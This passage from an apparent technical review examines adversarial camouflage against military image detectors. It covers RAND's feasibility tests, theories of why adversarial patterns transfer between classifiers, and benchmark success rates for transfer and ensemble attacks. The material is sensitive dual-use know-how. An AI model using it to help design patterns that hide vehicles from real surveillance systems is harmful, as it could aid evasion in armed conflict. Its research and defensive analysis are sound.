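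| When the pattern must work | At the moment he submits it | For months after he has fixed it |
| After a model update | He resumes his queries | He has to notice the change, redesign and repaint |

### What the designer does not know

The camouflage designer does not know the architecture of the opponent's model, its training images, the classes it distinguishes, or its confidence threshold for reporting an object. He also does not know what sensor supplies the frames, how the software preprocesses them, or when the builders will retrain the model.

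In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 report from the American research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues measured how much an attack depends on having the target network's architecture and training data. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and attacked it with FGSM. The network's accuracy fell from 73% on clean images to 8% when the attacker had its weights, 10% when he had its architecture and training data, 15% or 16% when he had only one of these, and 18% when he had neither. Heavily blurring the attacker's own training pictures raised the network's accuracy only from 18% to 20%.

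In these results, the attacker does only slightly worse without knowing the target network's internals, but the real gap is probably larger. Zhang and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 is so uniform that the attacker's network may have ended up very similar to the target. The attacker could also change every pixel of the image file. And the white-box figure comes from FGSM, so it is not an upper limit on what white-box attacks can achieve.

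If the opponent's model has a single class for all vehicles, a pattern that changes the surrogate's label from "tank" to "truck" achieves nothing. The three detectors in RAND's outdoor tests had no class for the Jeep the researchers used, and one of them often classified it as a building even without any pattern on it.

The decision threshold, which the opponent can change in seconds, has a similar effect. A pattern that lowers the confidence in "vehicle" from 0.9 to 0.4 hides the vehicle if the software reports objects above 0.5, but not if it reports everything above 0.3.

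Preprocessing can weaken a pattern before the frame reaches the network. In an extreme case, Zhang and colleagues shuffled the pixels in a way that the attacker could not easily copy. This made the attacks much less effective regardless of what the attacker knew, but it also lowered the network's accuracy on its normal task by about 20%. A gentler option is to enlarge or shrink each frame, since patterns tend to work only within a limited range of sizes. The sensor matters even more, because a printed pattern that works against a camera has no effect on radar.

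Of the seven unknowns, only retraining happens after the designer has fixed the pattern. In RAND's clearest test of retraining, which used radar, simulated metal reflectors on vehicles cut a detector's mAP from 57% to 32%, and retraining on images with reflectors brought it back to 56%. Zhang and colleagues expect much the same of camera systems. They think updating a model against a specific pattern is often trivial once someone has noticed the pattern, and they estimate that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks and installing new software takes hours. Reports from the field suggest that such retraining happens.

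### RAND's verdict on feasibility

For the outdoor tests, Zhang and colleagues optimised patches with full access to the three detectors. They fixed the printed patches to the Jeep or laid them on the ground along its route, and filmed from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. When they inserted the patches digitally, detection rates fell to nearly zero. The printed patches worked much less well. At about 100 feet, they could make a detector report two objects where there was one Jeep. Higher up, they stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

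Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. They consider such attacks possible in theory but usually infeasible, because the attacker must know too much and has too few practical ways to deliver the pattern. Against distant surveillance aircraft, they think a patch might have to be as large as a football field. They rule out patches on the roof of a moving vehicle or in its camouflage paint. They calculate that even if a pattern worked in 99% of frames, a camera recording 30 frames a second would identify the vehicle correctly once every 3.3 seconds.

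That calculation assumes errors in successive frames are independent. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so a detector that misses a vehicle in one will probably miss it in the next, and the gaps between detections could be much longer than 3.3 seconds. The argument about resolution is sound for high-altitude surveillance but weaker for a small attack drone that flies to within a few metres of its target.

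The study also covers only one vehicle, one method of making patches and three detectors of the same architecture. The report claims that simpler methods are often cheaper and more effective, but the measurements supporting this come from voice recordings. In those tests, slightly lowering the sampling rate cut speaker recognition from 82% to 32%, while an optimised attack cut it only to 70%. Zhang and colleagues did not test their patches against ordinary camouflage nets or plain paint.

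The printed patches did poorly even against the models the researchers had optimised them on. A designer who does not know the target model faces the same physical difficulties, plus the uncertainty of transfer.

### When the black box turns grey

The designer may learn more about his target than this account assumes. The Dutch group lists captured hardware as one route to white-box access, and even if encryption hides the weights, the designer can still query a working device. Suya and colleagues use a similar case, a model locked inside hardware that the attacker owns, as their example of unlimited query access.

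With such a device, an attacker can make numbers of queries that would be impractical with a painted truck. At 30 pictures a second, 11,550 queries take less than seven minutes. If each step also averaged over 100 views of the object, the same attack would take about 11 hours. An attack using only labels would take more than 100 days with the same averaging, and the opponent may have replaced the model by then.

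Publicly available models give the designer a smaller advantage. Few developers train a detector from scratch, and many fine-tune a published base model on their own images. A designer who guesses the base model correctly therefore has a surrogate that shares much of the target's training. Suya and colleagues caution that suitable pretrained models are common for ordinary images but may not exist in security-critical fields.

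A defender who suspects that someone has stolen a model can replace it, which turns the white-box attack into a transfer attack. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of this defence in which the defender splits the training data, builds several models and keeps the spares in reserve. Each model is weaker because it learns from less data. Under the same black-box attack, a network trained on all the data kept an accuracy of 18%, while three networks each trained on a third of the data kept only 10% to 12%. The researchers therefore recommend keeping spares mainly where theft is likely.

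## Why do patterns carry over to some classifiers and not to others?

A pattern made on a surrogate fools the target model if it also moves the target's score far enough in the wrong direction to change the prediction. An example with two small linear classifiers shows how a pattern can fail to transfer even when the models have much in common.

### Two classifiers and four pixels

Suppose an image has four pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. Each classifier computes a weighted sum of the pixels, adds a constant, and labels the image "military" if the total is positive. The surrogate has weights *w* = (2, −1, 1, −2) and a constant of 1.2, and the target has weights *v* = (2, 1, −1, −1) and a constant of 0.7. The clean image is mid-grey, with every pixel at 0.5, and both classifiers give it a score of 1.2.

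The best pattern against *w* moves each pixel by ε against the sign of its weight, so it darkens the first and third pixels and brightens the second and fourth. The absolute values of the weights add up to 6, so the pattern lowers the score by 6ε and flips the label once ε exceeds 1.2/6, or 0.2. For *v* the absolute values add up to 5, so the best pattern against *v* needs ε above 0.24 to flip the label.

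The *w* pattern has much less effect on *v*. Darkening the first pixel lowers *v*'s score by 2ε, and brightening the fourth lowers it by ε. But *v*'s weights for the second and third pixels have the opposite signs to *w*'s, so changing those pixels raises the score by ε each. The net fall is only ε, so pushing the score below zero would take an ε above 1.2, which is more than the whole range from black to white. Starting from mid-grey, each pixel can change by at most 0.5, which leaves *v*'s score at 0.7.

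| Pattern | Change to the four pixels | ε needed against *w* | ε needed against *v* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against *w* | −ε, +ε, −ε, +ε | 0.2 | 1.2 (impossible) |
| Best against *v* | −ε, −ε, +ε, +ε | 0.6 (impossible from mid-grey) | 0.24 |
| Best against both | −ε, −ε/4, +ε/4, +ε | 0.343 | 0.343 |

This is hard to predict from the usual measure of similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Here the cosine is 4/(√10 × √7), or about 0.48, which looks like fairly good agreement. Partial alignment may therefore not be enough for a pattern to carry over. It often is enough in real images, because fooling a surrogate with 150,528 inputs takes only a tiny ε and the attacker can use several times as much, but a designer whose paint only just fools his own classifier has no such margin.

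The last row of the table shows how large ε must be for one pattern to work on both classifiers. Adding the two lists of weights gives (4, 0, 0, −3), so no pattern can lower the two scores by more than 7ε in total, and the smaller of the two falls can't exceed 3.5ε. The best joint pattern reaches that limit and works once ε exceeds 1.2/3.5, or about 0.343. This is 71% more than is needed for *w* alone and 43% more than is needed for *v* alone. The pattern changes the two pixels on which the classifiers agree by the full ε and hardly changes the others. In camouflage, a larger ε means more contrast or a larger painted area. The designer has to know *v* to calculate the joint pattern, so in practice he replaces *v* with other surrogates.

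### How much of the white-box effect survives

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a general version of this calculation. For a small change to the image, the target's loss rises by roughly the change multiplied by the target's slopes. If the budget caps the overall size of the change, the attacker's best move is to follow the surrogate's gradient, and the result is

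rise in the target's loss ≈ ε × size of the target's gradient × cosine between the two gradients

The cosine is 1 in a white-box attack, so its value for another classifier is the share of the white-box effect that remains after transfer. When the change to each pixel is capped, the measure changes slightly because the attacker uses only the signs of the surrogate's slopes. In the four-pixel example, the remaining share is 1/5 from *w* to *v* and 2/6 from *v* to *w*, well below the cosine of 0.48. The two shares differ, so transfer can be easier in one direction than in the other.

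The designer cannot control the size of the target's gradient. A model with a large gradient is easy to fool with almost any roughly suitable pattern, while a model with a small gradient is hard to fool even with a well-aligned one. Demontis and colleagues link large gradients to complexity, meaning how closely a model can fit its training data. Developers can reduce complexity by regularisation, which penalises large weights during training.

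Their third factor is the variability of the surrogate's loss, which is how much the loss at a given point would change if the surrogate were retrained on a fresh sample of similar data. If it would change a lot, the peak the attack has climbed may be an accident of one training run, and the target may have no peak there.

To test this, Demontis and colleagues trained surrogates and targets on separate sets of 5,900 handwritten 8s and 9s. They used six kinds of model, including neural networks and random forests, each in a simple and a complex version. The better the gradients aligned, the closer the transfer attack came to the white-box result. Simple surrogates transferred better on average, even with only a fifth of the training data, and tests on Android malware gave similar results. The relation between alignment and transfer is therefore well supported for small problems. But the designer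 cannot measure the alignment without the target's gradient, and the formula does not explain why two separately trained models should have similar gradients.

### Similar weights

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* gives the earliest detailed answer. It proposes that neural networks trained by current methods all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. A linear classifier that generalises well learns nearly the same weights from different samples of the same data. If so, the networks share approximately those weights, and a change to the image that opposes the weights lowers the correct class's score in all of them.

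The paper compared the wrong labels that different models gave to adversarial digits made on a maxout network, a deep network built from linear pieces. When the maxout network and a plain linear classifier were both wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. With nine possible wrong digits, chance would give about 11%. An RBF network, which responds mainly to images close to stored prototypes and is much less linear, agreed with the maxout network 54.3% of the time when both were wrong.

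The gap between 84.6% and 54.3% fits the theory, but 54.3% is far above chance for a model meant to represent non-linear behaviour. The researchers suggest that the RBF network is partly linear too, since it agrees with the linear classifier about as often. Some of the agreement may have a simpler cause, such as a 4 looking like a 9. The researchers acknowledge that their hypothesis doesn't explain every mistake that transfers.

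Another experiment in the paper tested whether networks have individual quirks that cancel out in a group. The researchers trained twelve maxout networks that differed only in their random seeds, and averaged their answers. Images made to fool one member gave the group an error rate of 87.9%, against 91.1% for images made to fool all twelve. Networks with the same architecture and training data evidently share nearly all of this weakness. They may still have broadly similar slopes despite the kinks that *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* found along the attack's path.

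### Shared directions and neighbouring boundaries

If a target only has to share some of the surrogate's weak directions, the number of those directions matters. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, looked for mutually perpendicular directions that all fool the same model. If a pattern succeeds whenever it has at least a fraction α of the gradient's full effect, then at most 1/α² perpendicular directions can succeed, rounded down and limited by the number of pixels. For example, if 15% of the effect is enough, up to 44 directions can succeed.

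On two simple networks for handwritten digits, the group found an average of 44.28 such directions per image, of which 24.87 also fooled the second network. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the first network in 99% of cases and the second in 89%. The results were weaker for two convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters and are closer to the models developers use for photographs. For these, the group found an average of 15.18 directions, of which only 2.24 transferred. The allowed perturbation was also large, equivalent to shifting all 784 pixels by about 0.18.

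Tramèr and colleagues then measured the distance between the models' decision boundaries. Moving from a digit in the adversarial direction, they reached the first network's boundary after an average distance of 1.64, and the second network's boundary was only 0.32 away from it. An attack that modestly overshoots the surrogate's boundary will therefore usually cross the target's as well. Adversarially training the target widened the gap to 0.63, which is still far too small to stop an attack with a perturbation budget of 5.

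The idea of a shared subspace has since had only partial support. *PubDef* (2023) took 264 attacked versions of the same small photograph, made on different source models, and checked whether a few directions could account for most of the variation between them. It reports some evidence that they could for attacks made on robustly trained models.

Tramèr and colleagues also found a pattern that can be computed from the data alone, without a surrogate model. They separately averaged all the 3s and all the 7s in a collection of digits, then shifted each test image along the difference between the two averages. This lowered a linear model's accuracy from 98.2% to 39% and a fully connected network's from 99.3% to 43%. A convolutional network still classified 76% of the images correctly. The method is cruder than a gradient attack, since a faint "ghost" of the other digit was visible in some images.

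Tramèr and colleagues constructed a counter-example in which two accurate but vulnerable models have separate weaknesses despite being trained on the same data. At first, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between a linear and a quadratic classifier for 3s and 7s. They then gave two central pixels the same sign in every 7 and opposite signs in every 3. A quadratic model can multiply the two pixels and use the sign of the product to classify the image, which a linear model cannot do. After training on these images, the usual attack still fooled the linear model, and flipping the sign of the product fooled the quadratic one. Neither attack worked on the other model, and fooling both required combining the two patterns. The case is artificial, and the paper leaves open whether any real collection of images behaves like it.

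### Predictive features that people do not see

Training rewards a classifier for using anything in an image that predicts the label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as a function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number. With labels *y* of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst change allowed. The paper proposes that photographs contain many features that are useful but not robust, such as faint textures that people ignore. Separately trained models learn many of the same ones, so a pattern that reverses them misleads several models at once.

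Their main experiment trained a network on photographs whose labels all looked wrong to a person. They altered each photograph slightly so that a standard network mislabelled it, for example calling a dog "cat", and stored it in a new training set under the false label. They then trained a fresh network on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, it got 63.3% right when the false labels were random, and 43.7% when every class had a fixed false label, so that visible features pointed to the wrong answer. Chance is 10%, and a normally trained network reached 95.3%. The small changes therefore carried real information about the class named in the false label.

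Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on images altered with a ResNet-50 and given fixed false labels. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images. Five architectures are too few for the correlation to be strong evidence, but the theory did predict it. Ilyas and colleagues also cite work by Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer and found that a network cannot learn a good classifier from them. It seems that the adversarial examples that transfer use real regularities in the data, while the others use faults of a single model.

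*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that these features are generally useful, since the experiments extract them from models trained on labelled images. The objection matters less for transfer than for the larger theory, because a surrogate and a target that both learned from labels can share a shortcut even if it would be useless to a model trained some other way.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) propose a newer explanation in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, based on how networks store what they have learned. Networks represent more concepts than they have internal dimensions, so the concepts interfere with one another. For example, three concepts can share two dimensions if their directions lie 120 degrees apart, but strengthening one by a full unit then weakens the reading of each of the others by half a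 unit. An attacker can exploit this interference. In small synthetic models where the researchers controlled how concepts were crowded together, crowding alone was enough to make the models vulnerable. Models trained on similar data crowded their concepts together in similar ways, which would explain why attacks transfer between them. Results from synthetic models cannot establish how much of a large detector's vulnerability comes from this interference.

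*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) distinguishes between changing an image and changing a network's internal numbers directly. If two networks give identical outputs for every image but arrange their internal numbers differently, any change to the image affects both outputs in the same way, while a change made directly to one network's internal numbers will usually fail as an attack on the other. The paper reports the same contrast in real image classifiers. This is compatible with the interference theory, because rotating all the internal directions together changes every number but keeps the angles between concepts. Paint affects a classifier only through the image, so transfer is possible for camouflage.

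### Why slightly robust surrogates do better

If models share only some of their features, a surrogate is more useful when it relies on the widely shared ones. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, tested this with versions of ResNet-50 given different amounts of adversarial training. They altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each towards a randomly chosen wrong label, with a budget of 16/255. The table gives the share of altered photographs that other models assigned to the chosen label. The robustness setting is the overall size of the changes that the surrogate learned to resist.

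| Target model | Ordinary surrogate | Robustness 0.1 | Robustness 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, a convolutional network | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ViT, a transformer | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Springer and colleagues base their explanation on the theory of non-robust features. An ordinary surrogate relies on fragile features that few other models share. A slightly robust surrogate does not use the most fragile features but still shares some features with every model they tested. A highly robust surrogate lacks many of the features that ordinary targets use, so attacks on it do not alter those features. The best level of robustness depends on the target. For adversarially trained targets, they found that examples from ordinary surrogates failed and that success rose with the surrogate's robustness.

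*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023), a study unconnected with the RAND report, traces the rise and fall to two quantities: the surrogate's smoothness, or how little its gradient changes as the image changes, and the cosine between the surrogate's and the target's gradients. The paper proves a lower bound on the chance of transfer. For an accurate surrogate and a strong attack, the bound has roughly the form *C* − *k*√(1 − *S*), where *C* and *k* are positive and *S* is the lowest cosine found on any image. Because *S* describes the worst image, the bound may be too low to guarantee anything in practice, but it indicates what to measure.

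The measurements fit a trade-off between smoothness and cosine. A little adversarial training made the surrogate much smoother and reduced the cosine only slightly. With more training, the gain in smoothness levelled off while the cosine kept falling. This qualifies the advice to prefer simple surrogates, because a very smooth model's gradients can still point in the wrong direction.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the cosine falls because adversarial training shifts the surrogate's training data away from the target's. They tested this with augmentation, which modifies training pictures to improve accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, attacks made on an ordinary surrogate transferred to a ResNet-50 in 79.9% of cases. Training the surrogate with heavy use of CutMix, which pastes a piece of one picture into another and mixes their labels, lowered the rate to 19.5%. Surrogates trained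 to improve both smoothness and alignment reached 98.6%. The augmentations that produced the most accurate surrogates also produced the worst transfer, so accuracy alone is a poor basis for choosing a surrogate.

Two papers seem to disagree about whether attacks transfer better from robust surrogates. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) finds that they do, and its maps of which pixels matter to a network suggest why. Ordinary networks concentrate on small spots that differ from model to model, while robust ones draw on broader features. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by robustness and found no reliable relation to transfer, with correlations between −0.5 and 0.5. But the ranking included no undefended models, so it does not compare slight robustness with none. A correlation would also miss a benefit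 that rises and then falls as robustness increases.

### Architecture or training data

According to the theory of unseen features, the common cause is in the training data, and the pattern made from average digits also points to the data. The theory of similar weights involves both data and architecture, since the data determine the weights but only fairly linear architectures will share them. Interference also involves both, because the network's size limits its internal dimensions and the data determine which concepts must share them. Gradient alignment measures the combined effect of data and architecture without separating them. The counter-example with the two altered pixels depends only on architecture.

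Patterns clearly carry over better between models with closely related architectures. *Defense That Attacks* reports strong transfer within a family even from ordinary surrogates, for instance from DenseNet121 to DenseNet201 or from a small vision transformer to a larger one. It also cautions that an attacker who does not know the target model cannot count on finding a surrogate from the same family.

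*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) compared the two factors and found that which one mattered more depended on the attack. A shared backbone (the main body of the network) mattered more in one attack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more in the other, a Carlini-Wagner attack averaged over random transformations. Camouflage designers also average over transformations, so the second result is probably the closer guide for them, although deepfake detectors detect traces of forgery rather than vehicles. The study did not measure gradients, so its account of the mechanism is an interpretation.

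A camouflage designer who knows neither the architecture nor the training data can guess the data more accurately than the architecture, because any accurate model of military vehicles has to learn from how those vehicles look. His photographs will still differ from the opponent's in camera, height, season and labelling, and if Zhang and colleagues are right about shifts in the data, each difference lowers the alignment between his surrogate model and the target. They also cite a large study of attacks under realistic conditions, which concluded that the only way to find a good surrogate was trial and error, and that requires a target to try the pattern on.

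Testing the pattern on a stand-in classifier only partly substitutes for testing it on the real target. As *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* points out, a low transfer rate may mean that the surrogate and the target are a poor match, even if the target is not robust. A high rate may also mean that the stand-in happens to resemble the surrogate, especially if both came from the same published base model.

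## Which design methods raise the success rate on unseen classifiers?

An attack that only raises the surrogate's loss soon begins to exploit features specific to that network. In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues altered 1,000 photographs using a ResNet-50 and tested them on other networks. The I-FGSM images nearly always fooled the ResNet-50 but fooled ViT only 7.5% of the time, and some of those may be images that ViT mislabels even without the attack. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, while ViT is a vision transformer that splits a picture into tiles and compares them with one another.

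Researchers have proposed over a hundred ways to stop an attack from fitting its surrogate too closely. These methods differ mainly in which part of the calculation they change.

### Steadier gradients

MI-FGSM adds momentum to I-FGSM. It keeps a running total *g* of past gradients and steps along the total instead of the latest gradient:

*g*ₜ₊₁ = μ · *g*ₜ + ∇ₓ*L* / ‖∇ₓ*L*‖₁

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π( *x*ₜ + α · sign(*g*ₜ₊₁) )

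Dividing by ‖∇ₓ*L*‖₁, the sum of the absolute slopes, gives each new gradient the same weight. The factor μ, usually 1, sets how much of the old total remains. Slopes that keep the same sign from step to step add up, while those that keep flipping cancel out. Accumulating gradients this way raised the success rate on ViT from 7.5% to 14.5%.

VMI-FGSM also looks at the gradient in the neighbourhood of the current image. It computes

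*V*(*x*) = E[ ∇*L*(*x* + *r*) ] − ∇*L*(*x*), with *r* a small random change

and adds *V* to the current gradient. As Wang and colleagues write the formula, the current gradient then cancels, so the attack follows the average slope of its surroundings. It reached 31.9% on ViT. GRA also averages nearby gradients, but it takes smaller steps at pixels whose slope has just changed sign, and it reached 46.3%.

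The best method in this family, MEF, reached a success rate of 68.4%. It searches around the current image for the points where the loss is lowest and changes the image to raise the loss there, which moves it towards a broad plateau of high loss instead of a narrow peak. If the target's loss has a similar shape but is slightly shifted, an image in the middle of a plateau still has a high loss, while one on a narrow peak may not.

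### Random changes to the image

Another family changes the picture before computing the gradient:

*g* = average of ∇ₓ*L*(*f*(*T*(*x′*)), *y*) over random transformations *T*

DI, an early input-transformation method, resizes the picture at random and pads it back to its full size. Later methods shuffle blocks of the picture, bend it or mix in other photographs. The arithmetic is the same as for expectation over transformation, but Athalye and colleagues wanted their pattern to survive real changes of viewpoint, whereas these transformations make one surrogate behave somewhat like several. A camouflage designer who averages over camera angles probably gets some of this benefit too.

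Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, applied perspective changes like those a moving camera produces, but only to image files. Plain MI-FGSM attacks built on ResNet-50 succeeded against ConViT, a transformer, in 13.7% of cases. Adding elastic distortions raised this to 23.0%, and adding perspective changes raised it to 49.3%. Stronger distortion helped only up to a point, after which the images became too warped to give useful gradients.

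OPS has the highest success rate in the benchmark, 90.6% on ViT. It combines many transformations with random perturbations and averages the results. Liang and colleagues measured only 79.5% for the same method, surrogate architecture and budget. L2T, which searches for good combinations of transformations, reached 73.6% in their tests and 63.2% in those of Wang and colleagues. The groups used different image sizes and step sizes, and may have used different versions of the networks, so a ten-point gap between methods tested by different groups is weak evidence that one is better.

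### Gains from unequal settings

*Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested 23 attacks against 11 defences and found that some published gains came from unfair comparisons. DI normally computes each step's gradient on one transformed copy of the picture. Several later methods averaged gradients over multiple copies, but their inventors compared them with single-copy DI. When every method used the same number of copies, DI beat all the later ones tested. Zhao and colleagues judged only about half of the comparisons in earlier papers to be fair.

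The 2026 benchmark is consistent with this finding. On ViT, DI had a success rate of 27.5%, while DEM, which averages several copies resized in different ways, reached 48.2%. Admix, a newer method that mixes in other photographs, reached only 32.5%. Several recent gradient methods also did worse than the older VMI-FGSM.

Liang and colleagues still ran each earlier method with its original settings, so DI, which used fewer copies, scored 29.7% on ViT, while four methods that used 20 copies scored between 45.6% and 60.0%. In a separate test, just shifting the picture, also with 20 copies, scored 43.0%. Much of the apparent progress since DI may therefore come from the extra copies. The comparison among the four 20-copy methods is fairer, and the perspective attack beat the next best of them by only about two points. The study by Zhao and colleagues predates the strongest current methods, so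 it doesn't show that DI would match OPS.

### Features, backward passes and generators

Some methods replace the loss. A network's final scores depend heavily on that particular network, while its middle layers respond to more general features, so the attacker maximises

*d*( *f*ₗ(*x′*), *f*ₗ(*x*) )

where *f*ₗ is the output of layer *l* and *d* is a measure of difference. Early versions treated all features alike. Later ones give each feature a weight, and the choice of weights matters a great deal. FIA, an influential early version, scored 12.6% on ViT, below the 14.5% of the MI-FGSM attack it builds on. BFA scored 52.7%, the best in this family. It uses images from partway through an ordinary attack to estimate which features only the surrogate relies on, and gives those less weight.

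Other methods leave the surrogate's answers unchanged but alter how the software calculates slopes backwards through it. Many networks use a step called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and therefore passes back no slope for them. BPA replaces that slope with the slope of a smoother function:

σ(*z*) · (1 + *z* · (1 − σ(*z*))), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

At *z* = −0.5, BPA passes back 26% of the signal instead of none. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong for the surrogate but keeps information that the exact gradient loses. BPA scored 41.4% on ViT.

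DRA retrains the surrogate so that its gradients line up with the directions in which an image becomes less typical of its class in the data. This should help if models share weaknesses because they learn from similar data, and DRA scored 75.3%.

The last family of single-surrogate methods trains a generator. LTP trains its generator to make the altered picture's features as different as possible from the original's, and scored 53.5%. DSVA scored slightly higher, but its training used vision transformers, so its result on ViT does not isolate transfer from a convolutional network.

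The table shows the share of images that each target misclassified when the attacker used a ResNet-50 to design the attack. Swin is another vision transformer. The adversarially trained model probably mislabels about 40% of the images even without an attack.

| Method | What it changes | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | Nothing (baseline) | 7.5% | 15.7% | 39.7% |
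| MI-FGSM | Gradient, by momentum | 14.5% | 28.1% | 40.6% |
| GRA | Gradient, by averaging | 46.3% | 70.9% | 49.7% |
| MEF | Gradient, by seeking plateaus | 68.4% | 88.3% | 47.6% |
| OPS | Input image | 90.6% | 96.3% | 60.9% |
| BFA | Loss | 52.7% | 82.3% | 44.6% |
| BPA | Backward pass | 41.4% | 65.3% | 43.9% |
| DRA | Surrogate's weights | 75.3% | 86.4% | 70.8% |
| LTP | Trains a generator | 53.5% | 94.1% | 41.1% |

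LTP looks strong against Swin but has almost no effect on the adversarially trained model. DRA has the best result on that model, so the choice of method depends on whether the designer expects a defended target or an ordinary network.

These results are for untargeted attacks. When Wang and colleagues required a particular wrong label, the success rate of OPS fell to 13.0% on ViT, and L2T, the best of the transformation methods, reached 41.5%. A designer who needs a tank to be classified as a civilian lorry should expect rates closer to these targeted ones.

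### Attacking several surrogates at once

An ensemble attack optimises one pattern against several surrogates, in the hope that a weakness they all share is common in other models too. With *T* surrogates *f*₁ to *f*_T, the simplest version maximises the average loss:

(1/*T*) · Σ *L*( *f*ᵢ(*x′*), *y* )

The attacker can instead average the surrogates' confidences, or their raw scores, and compute a single loss from the result. The choice matters once the pattern has fooled some surrogates but not others. Suppose one surrogate still gives the correct class a confidence of 0.9 and another gives it 0.01. With averaged cross-entropy losses, the push on each surrogate's raw score for the correct class is proportional to 1 minus its confidence, or 0.1 and 0.99, so most of the push goes to the network that the pattern already fools. With averaged confidences *p*, the push is proportional to *p*(1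 − *p*), or 0.09 and about 0.01, so most of it goes to the network that the pattern has not yet fooled. Averaging the raw scores pushes both equally.

Attacking several networks together raises the success rate even when they are weighted equally. Wang and colleagues attacked four convolutional networks this way with MI-FGSM and raised success on ViT to 32.2%, from 14.5% with the ResNet-50 alone. But GRA did better with one surrogate, so adding networks is not a substitute for a better attack.

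The best ensemble method in the benchmark, MBA, reached a success rate of 53.7%. It fine-tunes a surrogate once, estimates a probability distribution over the surrogate's weights, and samples many slightly different networks from that distribution. This takes much less computation than training many networks separately.

### When surrogates disagree

The gradients of an ensemble's surrogates may point in different directions. If *T* gradients have equal length and are at right angles to one another, their average is 1/√*T* as long as each one, or one eighth as long with 64 surrogates. The sign step restores the size of the change to the pattern, but the change still helps only slightly against each surrogate.

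In *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that as they added networks to a plain MI-FGSM ensemble, the combined gradient shrank towards zero and progress stalled. They recommend methods that favour directions on which the surrogates agree, such as CWA, or that reduce the variation between gradients, such as SVRE.

For small ensembles, the evidence for these remedies is mixed. In the benchmark's four-network test, CWA scored 23.9% on ViT and SVRE 31.5%, both below the 32.2% of plain averaging. Wang and colleagues conclude that methods that adjust weights or gradients do better than plain averaging, but their own results mostly contradict this. Four convolutional networks may not differ enough for the remedies to help.

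Disagreement is greater when an ensemble mixes convolutional networks with transformers. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025), Zou, Liu and colleagues covered the parts of each picture that mattered most to a small convolutional network. The accuracy of a related network fell by up to 30%, but the accuracy of two transformers fell by less than 10% because they relied on other parts of the picture.

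Their attack, NAMEA, uses this difference. At each step it computes one gradient on the picture as it stands. It then covers the area a surrogate relies on, computes another gradient on what remains, and combines the two. The researchers used two convolutional networks and two transformers as surrogates, with a budget of 8/255, and tested the results on 17 other networks:

| Attack on the same four surrogates | Average success on 9 transformers | Average success on 8 convolutional networks |
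|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, I-FGSM | 20.3% | 27.6% |
| NAMEA, I-FGSM | 46.7% | 51.0% |
| Plain averaging, with momentum and random resizing | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| NAMEA, with momentum and random resizing | 77.5% | 83.7% |

Momentum and random resizing improved the plain ensemble more than NAMEA did, though they work well combined with NAMEA. A designer with limited time should therefore add these simple techniques before trying to reconcile differences between the surrogate models.

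### More surrogates, or more varied ones

Liu and colleagues increased the number of surrogates from 1 to 64 and tested the patterns on seven networks outside the ensemble. The attacks were targeted, with a budget of 8/255, on 100 photographs. The success rate followed

success rate = α · log *T* + *C*

where α depends on the target's architecture, and *C* also depends on the target label and the attack's settings. Each doubling of the ensemble adds the same number of points, so going from 32 to 64 surrogates gains as much as going from one to two. They report a total gain of more than 30 points, or roughly five per doubling. The formula cannot hold indefinitely, since no rate can exceed 100%, and with few surrogates the result varied widely according to which networks they happened to choose.

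*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) reported higher targeted success with 20 surrogates than with 10 or 4. With 20, its attack succeeded almost every time within 50 queries because it used the target's outputs to set each surrogate's weight. A camouflage designer has to choose the weights without that feedback.

The number of networks in an ensemble is a poor measure of its effectiveness, since near-copies add little. Zou and colleagues also ran an attack that used copies of four surrogates from seven stages of their training, for a total of 28 networks. With I-FGSM, it succeeded 32.9% of the time on the transformers, compared with 46.7% for NAMEA, which used four networks. The methods also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

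*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) describes a way to choose varied surrogates for physical attacks on detectors. The method computes the cosine similarity between the gradients of each pair of candidates on sample images, starts with the least similar pair, and adds detectors by the same measure until the ensemble is large enough. This should cover more of the models an opponent might use, but the selected surrogates are also the most likely to have conflicting gradients, so the designer needs an attack that can handle them.

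### Testing on a model left out of the design

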